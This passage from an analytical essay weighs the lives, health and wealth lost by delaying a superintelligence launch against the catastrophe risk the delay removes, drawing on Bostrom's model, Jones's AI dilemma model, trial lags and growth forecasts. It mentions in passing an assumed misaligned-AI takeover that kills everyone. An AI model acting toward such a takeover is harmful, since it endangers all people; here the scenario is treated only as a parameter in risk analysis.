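| Logan Riggs | 0.1, possibly 0.02 | Concern mostly for one's own young children |
| Matthew Barnett | Closer to 1 than to 0.1 | His reading of common-sense values |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 0.1 | His overall view, including outside dangers during the delay |
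| Ryan Greenblatt | 0.002 | His own values if human deaths are the only cost of delay |
| habryka | 0.01 | His guess at what society would endorse |

Riggs reached 1 percentage point by rounding up the share of people who die each year. Another commenter, MichaelDickens, pointed out that this reasoning works only for someone who does not care at all about people not yet born, and Riggs agreed.

Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, wrote the comment that accepts a year of delay for a reduction in existential risk of 0.1 percentage points. Deaths during the delay account for very little of that threshold. He describes himself as mostly longtermist, meaning that he gives most weight to the very long-run future, and if deaths were the only downside he would wait a year for a reduction of just 0.002 points. The rest of the 0.1 comes from other things that could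 go wrong during the delay. He assumes that the US government is already taking strong action on AI risk, and he estimates a chance of around 1 percent a year that a shock leads to powerful AI being built under worse governance. If such a shock raised existential risk by ten percentage points on average, it would account for nearly all of the 0.1 points.

This also cleared up part of Greenblatt's disagreement with habryka, who had objected that no government would accept a 0.1 percent chance of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner. When Greenblatt explained that he was including outside shocks, habryka said the figure made sense.

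People who count only the living, and count them equally, would find the lower rates very hard to accept. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points saves 8.2 million people in expectation. If a launch would have saved the 62 million people who die during the year of delay, between seven and eight people die for each one saved. The ratio is about 76 to one at 0.01 points and nearly 380 to one at 0.002. Anyone who accepts such a rate must give weight to something else, such as future generations or the young, or doubt that a launch would save those 62 million people.

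Greenblatt thinks common-sense values also give a figure of around 0.1 points, but for a different reason. He thinks most people care more about their children growing up and humanity continuing for several generations than about defeating aging. He guesses they would say the deaths of children and younger adults matter five to ten times as much as whether people live to 130. Dividing 0.76 by five to ten gives 0.08 to 0.15, which is consistent with his figure.

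Barnett replied that people's behavior suggests otherwise. Societies spend heavily on health care and almost nothing on existential risk, governments run up debt, and birth rates are falling. Greenblatt answered that societies spend even less on curing aging. Barnett conceded that explicit funding is low but argued that much ordinary medicine, like anti-smoking campaigns, in effect fights aging.

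Spending is weak evidence for either of them, since people may neglect aging because they think nothing can be done about it. Kuruc and Manley report that the US National Institutes of Health gave its division of aging biology $390 million of its $45 billion budget in 2022, and they blame this partly on the mistaken belief that aging cannot be changed. Opinion also depends heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2013 Pew poll, 41 percent of respondents thought that treatments letting the average person live to at least 120 would be good for society. In a 2022 Public Policy Polling survey that described cellular aging as the root cause of cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease, 69 percent supported research to treat it.

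## How many of those deaths would faster AI prevent?

A year's delay would cause 62 million deaths only if superintelligence eventually prevented every death, and if launching it a year later postponed that by a full year. In practice, someone has to find the treatments, test them, get them approved, manufacture them and deliver them, and some patients will die anyway. So the yearly death toll is an upper limit on the deaths a year's delay could cause, and the actual number could be far lower.

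### Moving the mortality curve by one year

Suppose that 62 million people would die each year without new treatments, and that a superintelligence launched today finds those treatments within two years. Trials and approval take another four years, so the first patients receive the treatments after six. Coverage then rises by eight percentage points a year for ten years, until 80 percent of the people who need the treatments get them. Among those people, the treatments prevent 70 percent of deaths. Launching one year later would delay each of these steps by one year and change nothing else.

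| Deaths per year | Launch now | Launch in one year | Extra deaths from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 6 | 62.0 million | 62.0 million | 0 |
| Year 7 | 58.5 million | 62.0 million | 3.5 million |
| Year 12 | 41.2 million | 44.6 million | 3.5 million |
| Year 16 | 27.3 million | 30.8 million | 3.5 million |
| Year 17 onward | 27.3 million | 27.3 million | 0 |

The extra deaths fall in years 7 to 16 and add up to 34.7 million. That is exactly the drop in yearly deaths, from 62 million to 27.3 million, because a delay amounts to one more year at the old level instead of the new one. Yearly deaths cannot drop below zero, so a year of delay can't cost more than the whole yearly toll. (The toll that matters is the one in the years when the treatments spread, which will be somewhat higher than today's.)

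The time spent on discovery and trials does not change how many deaths a year's delay would cause. If trials took fourteen years instead of four, the delay would still cause 34.7 million deaths, but they would occur a decade later. But the lags matter a great deal to people alive now. In the example, more than 370 million people die in the six years before any treatment reaches a patient, even if superintelligence launches today. Longer lags also mean that a larger share of the people saved are not yet born today, and a presentist does not count them.

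The example also assumes that launching a year later delays the treatments by a full year, which is true only if nothing else is holding them up. If a shortage of trial sites or factures meant that no treatment could reach patients before 2036, a one-year delay now might cause no extra deaths. So the number of extra deaths is the product of four things: yearly deaths, the share of those deaths that the treatments prevent, the share of people who get them, and the fraction of a year by which a one-year launch delay holds back the treatments.

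| Case | Deaths prevented among people treated | People treated | Delay in treatments | Extra deaths | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everything works | 90% | 95% | 12 months | 53 million | 0.65 points |
| The example above | 70% | 80% | 12 months | 35 million | 0.42 points |
| Testing is the bottleneck | 70% | 80% | 6 months | 17 million | 0.21 points |
| Mostly rich countries benefit | 70% | 20% | 12 months | 9 million | 0.11 points |

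Each percentage point of catastrophe probability equals 82 million expected deaths, so the last column divides the extra deaths by 82 million. In the bottom row, the reduction in catastrophe probability needed to justify a year's delay is about a seventh of the 0.76 points implied by the full death toll.

### What the optimists predict

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known optimistic forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. His basic prediction, as quoted in Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, is that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Those 5 to 10 years begin only when "powerful AI" arrives. Amodei predicted a tenfold speedup rather than a thousandfold one because he allowed for the time that experiments and clinical trials take.

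Amodei's recent predictions are bolder. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that in September he predicted AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him telling prospective investors in Anthropic in November that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. He was selling shares at the time, although he had been saying similar things for two years. The November prediction is consistent with his essay only if powerful AI is already here or very close. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AI might help cure all disease within a decade or so. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called Amodei's ten-year timeline impossible.

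The age-adjusted death rate has fallen by about two thirds since 1950. If AI delivered a century of progress in a decade, and the first 75 years' worth matched the progress since 1950, the rate would fall by two thirds again, close to the 70 percent in the example. That estimate may be too high, because much of the earlier fall came from saving children, and rich countries have few child deaths left to prevent.

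Cutting an adult's risk of dying by two thirds would still not bring her near the 1,400 years that Bostrom assumes. That risk doubles roughly every eight years, so the cut would make her as likely to die as someone about 13 years younger, and she would gain about a dozen years of life. By the same reasoning, curing all cancer, which causes about a sixth of deaths, would add only about two years. Gaining centuries requires treatments that stop or reverse aging. Amodei's essay raises the possibility of doubling the human lifespan, but a world without cancer or heart disease could still be far from that.

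### From the laboratory to the patient

Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* that pharmaceutical executives doubt AI can eliminate major diseases within a decade because, they argue, it cannot bypass drug development, clinical trials and regulatory approval. Part of the delay is paperwork, which AI can do quickly. Constantin reports that Anthropic's founders told investors its systems can cut the time needed to write a trial report from months to minutes. But much of a trial is spent waiting to see what happens to the patients. A drug meant to prevent heart attacks over ten years needs years of observation, and a drug meant to slow aging may need more.

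A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening is a good example because the product is software and needs no factory. Researchers began enrolling women in 2021, and Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Among about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, without raising more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. So after almost five years, there is good evidence that AI helps doctors find cancers, but none yet that it reduces deaths. In earlier results from the trial, AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, which might matter more in countries with few radiologists.

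Drugs designed with AI are at an early stage too. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a drug target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a drug that acts on it. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a twelve-week trial of the drug in 71 patients. Patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98 milliliters more air on average than at the start, while patients on a placebo lost 20 milliliters. This is encouraging, but each group had fewer than twenty patients, and the trial mainly tested safety. Only larger and longer trials can show whether the drug keeps people alive.

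Trials can go faster when people want them to. In 2020, British researchers took only about three months to show that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, saved the lives of hospital patients with severe COVID-19. It helped that thousands of patients were available at once and that most deaths occurred within weeks. Regulators can also move faster. In June 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration announced a program to review selected drugs in one or two months instead of ten to twelve. That saves less than a year from a process that often takes a decade.

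Superintelligence could probably save more time by choosing better drugs. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval, so better predictions would spare patients many failed attempts, even if each trial took as long as before. Superintelligence might also find early signs in the blood that predict who will live longer, so that researchers would not have to wait for deaths. Researchers would still have to convince regulators that those signs were reliable, and the first proof would take time. For now, the "testing is the bottleneck" row seems to fit the evidence better than the top row.

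Bostrom also treats these delays inconsistently. He doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would quickly reduce deaths, because new treatments must go through long trials and then take time to reach people around the world. Yet his models reduce mortality as soon as superintelligence launches. Suppose people had to wait eleven years after a launch, which is the six-year lag in the example plus half of the rollout. At his mortality rate of 1 in 40 a year, about a quarter of them would die first, and average life expectancy after a successful launch would be roughly 1,070 years instead of 1,400. This would hardly change his best launch date, since the same wait would follow every date. But many of the old and sick people whose deaths make the argument urgent would die even if superintelligence launched tomorrow.

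### Other ways to save the same people

Premise 3 holds only if superintelligence would bring the cures sooner than other research would. One commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that humanity does not have to choose between building superintelligence and giving up hope of radical progress. Developers could build AI that is very good at biology without giving it general abilities or letting it act on its own. A tool that designs proteins, for example, does not need to be able to run a company or break into a computer.

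How much specialized AI would help depends on what limits medical progress. If the main limit is testing, a specialized system might bring cures almost as soon as superintelligence would, because both would need the same trials. A general system might bring them much sooner if progress depends on deep insights into how aging works. Bostrom agrees that AI could speed up longevity medicine before full superintelligence exists. He takes this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible, when the AI available for medical research would be most capable.

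More money could also speed up longevity research, since only a small share of the US medical research budget goes to the biology of aging. Another commenter suggested raising human intelligence so that people could solve both aging and AI safety themselves. If that meant waiting for a new generation to grow up, most of today's elderly people would be dead by then.

In brain preservation, a form of what is usually called cryonics, doctors would use chemicals and cold to keep the structure of a dying person's brain intact, in the hope that future medicine could restore the person. This could let people wait for advanced technology, but it doesn't replace that technology. One commenter pointed out that Bostrom's reasoning supports cryonics at least as well as it supports launching superintelligence. Someone who is certain to die otherwise has little to lose by trying cryonics, and a failed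 attempt wouldn't kill anyone else.

In surveys by researchers who favor preservation, the median neuroscientist gave a 40 percent chance that a well-preserved brain retains its long-term memories, and doctors typically gave a 25 percent chance that such a patient could ever be revived. If the doctors are right and everyone who dies is preserved, a year of delay would mean 46.5 million lives lost instead of 62 million. If only 1 percent are preserved, preservation would save about 155,000 people, and the total would barely change.

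Bostrom also worries about uptake. He thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, and have done so for decades, but almost nobody has signed up. The prospect of leaving their society and waking up in another one may put people off. He expects longevity medicine to spread more easily, though it might be expensive, and technical progress has been slow so far.

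### How likely is a cure without superintelligence?

In the same exchange, a commenter objected that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in detail but treats life extension without superintelligence only as a sensitivity check, a side calculation that shows how the answer would change under a different assumption. He never says how likely it is. Another commenter defended him, saying he does discuss such breakthroughs and finds that they lengthen the best delay. This is true but doesn't answer the complaint, because readers still can't tell how much weight to give those results. Bostrom added the remarks about slow progress and low uptake, and apologized that they contained "nothing numerical".

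Even a modest chance of gaining those years without superintelligence would lower the probability of catastrophe at which launching stops raising life expectancy. His simplest comparison is between never launching, which leaves a person 40 years of life, and launching at once, which gives her 1,400 if there is no catastrophe. On those figures, launching raises life expectancy unless the probability of catastrophe is above 97 percent. If she also has a 10 percent chance of getting the same 1,400 years by some other route before she dies, she can expect 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 1,400 = 176 years without superintelligence, and the limit falls to 87 percent. If the chance of another route is 50 percent, she can expect 720 years, and the limit is 49 percent.

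These alternatives do little for people who will die next year. A therapy that arrives in 2045 would not reduce the deaths caused by delaying a launch now, but it would make delays after 2045 less harmful. It also gives everyone who might live that long much more to lose in a catastrophe.

Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years for a much safer AI launch. They would face today's risk of death for the first five years and a tenth of it for the other 45, so fifty years of safety research would involve the same total risk as 9.5 years at today's rate.

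He also calculates how long to pause once superintelligence is technically ready, if mortality changes at that moment. In the scenario below, safety work reduces the catastrophe probability at 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. Each column gives a different catastrophe probability at the start of the pause. In every row except the last, people discount later years at 3 percent a year.

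| Yearly mortality during the pause | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 (doubled) | 2.9 months | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 1 in 40 (his usual rate) | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 1 in 1,400 | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18 years |
| 1 in 1,400, with a 1.5% discount rate | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |

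Several of the pauses last exactly 1.3 or 6.3 years because safety progress slows at those points. The third row is close to the second even though death is 35 times rarer. Bostrom explains that most of the safety gains come early in the pause, and that people who discount the future are impatient even if they are not dying. A 3 percent discount rate is a stronger reason to hurry than a 2.5 percent risk of death, so nearly abolishing death removes less than half of the pressure to launch. The last row also halves the discount rate, so lower mortality explains only part of its longer pauses.

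In another of his scenarios, researchers have spent twenty years reducing a 50 percent risk by a tenth each year before superintelligence is ready. The best pause is then 3.6 months, whether mortality stays at 1 in 40 or falls to 1 in 1,400. Better medicine justifies a long pause only when a lot of risk remains to be removed.

Bostrom thinks that if mortality changes sharply around that time, it is more likely to rise, since nearly superintelligent systems could help people make biological weapons or start wars. This worry is reasonable for the final months before a launch, but it is weaker for a longer delay that begins now, which would give longevity research and specialized AI time to lower mortality.

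### Would only the rich live longer?

Another commenter questioned the assumption that everyone would get the longer life. In his example, only about 3,000 billionaires live for 1,400 years, which raises average global life expectancy from 40 years to about 40.0005. A catastrophe probability above roughly 1 in 80,000 would then make launching a bad bet for the average person. Bostrom accepts that the country leading AI development and the people who take part in a successful launch might benefit more than others, but he leaves that question outside his paper.

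The billionaire case is extreme. A treatment for aging would have billions of potential customers, and governments would have a strong reason to pay for it because it could save them much of what they spend on elderly care. Drugs also tend to become far cheaper once their patents expire, and superintelligence might make them cheap to produce from the start.

A long wait for treatment among poorer people is much easier to imagine. Combination drug therapy made HIV manageable in rich countries from 1996, but more than a decade later most Africans with the virus still weren't receiving it, and many of them died. If treatments for aging spread in the same way, a large share of the yearly deaths would continue after the cure existed.

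Many deaths already follow this pattern. Most children who die before age five die of causes that doctors in richer countries can prevent or treat. Superintelligence might help such children by making their countries richer or their medicines cheaper, but vaccines, clinics and trained midwives could save many of them before it is launched.

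## What wealth and quality of life do people lose by waiting?

Supporters of faster AI expect superintelligence to make people richer as well as healthier. If machines did most of the work, goods and services would become cheap, far fewer people would be poor, and nobody would need to spend forty years in a dull or dangerous job. People with painful or disabling but nonfatal illnesses would get better treatment. With a delay, people alive today would wait longer for these benefits, and some would die before getting them.

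The size of the loss depends on how much AI speeds up growth. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year without superintelligence and 10 percent with it, a one-year delay leaves incomes about 7 percent lower in every later year, because it replaces a year of fast growth with a year of slow growth. If superintelligence raises growth only from 2.5 to 3.5 percent, the loss is about 1 percent.

### How fast might the economy grow?

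AI has added little to incomes so far. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that data-center construction and the accompanying stock market boom have raised US GDP by about 0.6 percent, purely by increasing demand. It finds only small and debatable signs of higher productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve, also finds small effects on productivity. The case that AI will bring abundance therefore rests on forecasts, which differ enormously.

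Most academic economists' forecasts are at the low end. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 69 economists surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026 typically expected US growth of 2.5 percent a year. They gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all industrial tasks. Even in that scenario, their median forecast was 3.5 percent, although their uncertainty about growth in 2050 ranged from 1 to 7 percent. They expected slow adoption, shortages of power and chips, and aging populations to limit growth.

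Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest economic growth of 4 to 5 percent a year for the next 10 to 15 years. They contrast this with forecasts by people close to the AI industry: 10 to 15 percent from Dario Amodei, 30 percent or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, and economic "doublings" from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, which they read as 100 percent a year. They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they disagree with the industry about how quickly better AI turns into more output.

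Many economists expect this to be slow because of weak links, which are tasks that limit total output when they are scarce. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) imagine that AI does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, and is infinitely productive at it. On their preferred assumptions, output rises by less than a fifth, because people still have to do the other tasks. But the result depends heavily on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. On more generous assumptions, output rises by half or even more than triples.

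In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if automation continues as it has across American business since 1950. If the whole economy starts to improve as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply by Bayesian Investor, predicts at least 30 percent growth by 2040, mainly because it forecasts earlier automation.

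For someone with thirty years left to live, annual growth of 2.5 percent would roughly double her income in that time, and growth of 10 percent would multiply it by 17.

### Jones's gamble

How much risk of death is that kind of wealth worth? Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who later worked with Tonetti, addressed this question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. An imaginary planner, who wants people to be as well off as possible, decides how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year it runs, consumption grows at a rate *g*, and there is a probability δ that everyone dies. After *T* years the planner switches it off, and the survivors keep their higher consumption forever. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once. The planner chooses *T* to maximize a quantity proportional to

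e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first factor is the chance of survival. The second is the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from a year of life at the new level of consumption, where c₀ is consumption today. Death has a utility of zero. The planner should keep going until

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and u′(c) is the utility of a little more consumption. Americans' willingness to pay to avoid small risks of death implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

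Jones assumes that AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and tries two yearly extinction risks, which he says are "completely made up". If the risk is 2 percent, the ratio of growth to risk is 5. A year of life is already worth more than five years of consumption, so the planner never turns the AI on. If the risk is 1 percent, the ratio is 10, and the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption.

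How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones represents this with a curvature parameter, γ. When γ is 1, utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility however rich people already are. When γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the last.

| Curvature (γ) | Years the AI runs | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk |
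|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The planner becomes so cautious because of the utilities behind these results. Jones's functions give an average American a utility of 6 today, whatever their curvature.

| Consumption | Utility if γ = 1 | Utility if γ = 2 | Utility if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 6 | 6 | 6 |
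| Doubled | 6.69 | 6.5 | 6.38 |
| Ten times today's | 8.30 | 6.9 | 6.495 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7 | 6.5 |

With γ at 2, a person loses 6 units a year in a catastrophe and gains only 1 from unlimited wealth. If she would otherwise stay at today's consumption forever, she should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death to become infinitely rich. But ordinary growth would also make her richer. In a second version of the model, with 2 percent growth without AI, she should accept at most a 7.1 percent chance.

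Jones considers γ = 1 unappealing because the planner would then accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also reports that most empirical estimates of γ are above 1. But this evidence comes from ordinary choices about saving and risk, and nobody has observed how people value a fiftyfold rise in income.

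These results concern whether to use AI at all, but the same utilities also determine how much a year's delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe to break even. The next table gives these break-even reductions in percentage points. It assumes everyone has 40 years left unless a catastrophe kills them, so superintelligence brings wealth but no extra life. The figures would be lower if they included the benefit of living through the year of delay before facing the risk.

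| Curvature (γ) | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% | AI raises growth from 2.5% to 3.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

So lost growth can matter as much as the 0.76 points calculated earlier from yearly deaths, but only if growth is very fast and extra consumption keeps its value. On more typical assumptions, it modestly strengthens the case for hurrying.

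### Why longer life changes the answer

Jones's second version also lets AI reduce mortality. Without AI, yearly mortality is 1 percent, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. A successful AI may halve that mortality rate. The planner now faces the extinction risk only once, at the start. The table gives the largest extinction risk the planner should accept.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, doubled lifespan | Unlimited consumption, same lifespan | Unlimited consumption, doubled lifespan |
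|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, doubling the lifespan matters far more than going from fast growth to infinite wealth. Jones explains that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units". A thousandth car adds little to a life, but another century of life has about the same value per year as the years lost to a catastrophe. In this model, halving mortality would justify a 25 percent risk of extinction even with no gain in wealth, because it raises a person's expected discounted years of life from 50 to about 67.

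Jones's planner counts people born later as well as those alive now. A presentist can still use these figures, since leaving out births and discounting later years at 1 percent gives the same results. But she should not use the paper's most striking figure, because it depends partly on new births. When Jones gives the future much more weight, the acceptable risk at γ = 2, with unlimited consumption and doubled lifespans, rises to 91 percent. Without births or discounting, it is about 52 percent.

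The person-affecting case for speed therefore depends much more on medicine than on money. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) accepts that AI's effect on growth will be modest for years, but similarly suggests that several more decades of healthy life could matter more to people than the growth itself.

### Extensions of the model

In an EA Forum post, Houlden (2024) extends Jones's work by allowing for 2 percent growth when the AI is off. With a 1 percent yearly risk and γ just above 1, the planner then runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37, because turning it off no longer ends all growth.

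Houlden also tests a six-month pause that makes the AI 5 or 10 percent less risky in each year it later runs. If extra consumption loses value quickly, the pause usually lowers welfare slightly. If it loses value slowly and the discount rate is low, the pause can raise the value of the future by as much as 3.27 percent. In August 2025, Houlden reported a mistake in a further calculation of the best pause length. With the corrected code, pausing is best in some additional cases.

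Growiec and Prettner get much more cautious results than Jones. They compare 1.75 percent growth without an AI takeover to much faster growth with one, and assume that a misaligned AI kills everyone at once. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, their planner accepts a 45 percent extinction risk if γ is 1, but only 0.28 percent if γ is 1.5 and about 0.001 percent if γ is 2.

The last two figures are hard to take literally. They match a model in which people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive, which makes a year of life worth roughly 430 years of consumption at γ = 1.5 and 47,000 years at γ = 2. Jones uses a value of six years, based on what people pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner also leave out longer lifespans, the one benefit that makes Jones's planner accept large risks. They still agree with Jones that wealth alone justifies little risk when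 γ is above 1.

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward. Fast growth requires machines to take over nearly every task, but an AI that excels at software alone could help someone attack the financial system or a virology lab. If so, people alive today could face much of the danger years before they see much of the wealth.

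### How much does a better life matter?

Bostrom includes quality of life in his own model by giving each year a weight, *q₀* before superintelligence and *q₁* after a successful launch. If people have 40 years left without superintelligence and *L* years with it, launching at once is better than never launching as long as the catastrophe probability is below

1 − (40 × *q₀*) / (*L* × *q₁*)

| Life after launch | Limit if *L* is 60 years | Limit if *L* is 1,400 years |
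|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 33.3% | 97.1% |
| Twice as good | 66.7% | 98.6% |
| Ten times as good | 93.3% | 99.7% |

A better quality of life raises the limit on acceptable risk substantially if superintelligence adds only twenty years to people's lives, but only slightly if it adds more than a thousand, because the limit is then already close to its maximum.

Quality of life has a larger effect on the best launch date, but the effect levels off. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's usual mortality rate, and a 3 percent discount rate, the best wait is 11.3 years if life after launch is no better than now. Bostrom finds that the wait drops to 6.7 years if life becomes twice as good. Extending his formula gives about 4.1 years for a life ten times as good and 3.6 years for one a thousand times as good.

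The effect levels off because the years before launch soon count for almost nothing compared with the better life after it, so what matters is reaching that life at all. Each year of waiting lowers the value of reaching it by about 5.5 percent, 2.5 from deaths and 3 from discounting. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion, which in this example holds until the risk falls to 34 percent. Multiplying the quality of life again changes neither the yearly loss in percentage terms nor the proportional gain from safety work.

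Under Jones's utilities, even a weight of two seems ambitious. With γ at 2, unlimited consumption would raise the utility of a year from 6 to 7, less than 1.2 times its current level. Even with γ at 1, doubling utility would take about 400 times today's consumption. Better health could add more for some people, but the usual QALY scale gives perfect health a weight of 1, so better health can double the quality of life only for those now at 0.5 or below. For everyone else, most of the improvement would have to come from something besides money or health, such as more freedom or better company.

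### Would people alive today receive the gains?

In all these models, everyone receives the average gain. But the fastest growth forecasts assume that machines will do nearly all the work, and most people live on wages. In Jones and Tonetti's full-automation scenario, which leads to explosive growth, the owners of capital eventually receive all income.

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr says in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026) that the poorer half of American households hold less than 3 percent of the country's wealth. They now receive about 18 percent of income. If all income went to owners in proportion to their wealth and governments did not intervene, the economy would have to grow about sixfold before these households were as well off as they are today. At 10 percent growth a year, that would take almost twenty years, and some people in these households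 would die before then.

Nothing on this scale is happening yet. Barr finds little evidence of job losses across the economy, although AI may have made it harder for young people to enter some occupations. Carollo and colleagues describe the effects on jobs as small and mixed. In one experiment that Barr cites, AI cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks by 40 percent and improved the results by 18 percent. Those who had done worst without AI gained the most. AI could narrow inequality if it mostly helps workers in this way.

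The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute survey are less hopeful about very rapid AI progress. In that scenario, they expect the share of American adults who have or want a job to fall from 62.6 percent to 55 percent by 2050. They attribute about half of that drop, or ten million jobs, to AI. They also expect the richest tenth to hold 80 percent of national wealth, a share last reached in 1939.

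Market power could make this worse. Barr warns that a few companies may come to dominate AI because the largest have the most data and computing power, and because AI helps them build better AI. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) finds that a monopolist would restrict the use of AI and so slow its economic effects. People who want the benefits soon therefore have reason to care about competition as well as the launch date. Concentrated wealth also tends to bring political influence, and people whose work nobody needs could not win a larger share of the wealth by striking.

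Atkinson (2026), in *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality*, argues that fears of soaring inequality rest on far-fetched assumptions about monopolies and mass job loss. The evidence so far mostly supports him. But someone who expects 30 percent growth because machines will replace nearly all workers can't make this argument, since they are already assuming mass job loss. Growth will probably be slower if jobs survive. If they disappear, most people's gains will depend on taxes, public ownership or the generosity of the machines' owners.

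### The world's poor

The best reply to these worries is that the poor have the most to gain. An extra $1,000 hardly affects a rich person but could double the income of someone in extreme poverty. Jones therefore suggests that people with low incomes would be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards.

His logarithmic function (γ = 1) supports this. If a successful launch multiplied consumption by ten and changed nothing else, an American who consumes $40,000 a year should accept a 28 percent risk of death, and someone elsewhere who consumes $4,000 should accept 38 percent. But if the poorer person's consumption rose by only 20 percent, she should refuse any risk above 5 percent.

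The functions with higher curvature are unreliable here, because Jones fitted his functions to average Americans and these give absurd answers for people this much poorer. With γ at 2, a year of life on less than about $5,700 has negative utility, so the planner would count it as worse than death. Billions of people live on less than that, and they plainly do not think their lives are worse than death.

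Poor countries might gain a lot from cheap AI even if they own none of it, because a medical or teaching system on a phone is most useful where doctors and teachers are scarce. But workers in these countries could lose export jobs to machines abroad, and a tax on American AI companies would mostly fund benefits for Americans.

Ending the worst poverty does not require superintelligence. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and doubling their incomes would cost less than 1 percent of world output. Ordinary growth adds more than that to the world economy every year, but little of that growth reaches them. Explosive growth would make such help far cheaper for everyone else, but people would still have to choose to give it.

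## How much risk of catastrophe could leave existing people better off?

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. The average person has 40 expected years of life without the launch, and (1 − *x*) × 1,400 with a launch that kills everyone with probability *x*. The launch therefore leaves her better off as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If the probability of catastrophe is 95 percent, she can expect 70 years. If it is 99 percent, she can expect only 14, which is fewer than she has without the launch.

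The earlier formula with the quality weights *q₀* and *q₁* extends to any death rates. Someone who faces a constant yearly mortality hazard *m* can expect to live another 1/*m* years. If the hazard is *m₀* without superintelligence and *m₁* after a successful launch, never launching gives *q₀*/*m₀* quality-adjusted years, and launching gives (1 − *x*) × *q₁*/*m₁*. Launching gives more when

*x* < 1 − (*q₀* × *m₁*) / (*q₁* × *m₀*)

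If quality of life stays the same, a launch that divides the death rate by 35 raises life expectancy as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 34/35, or about 97 percent. If the launch adds only twenty years of life, perhaps because aging proves hard to treat, the limit is the 33 percent given earlier.

### Where the 1,400 years come from

Bostrom gets the figure of 1,400 years by assuming that rejuvenation would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at 0.07 percent, the rate for young adults. People would then live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. He gets the equally rough figure of 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding the result.

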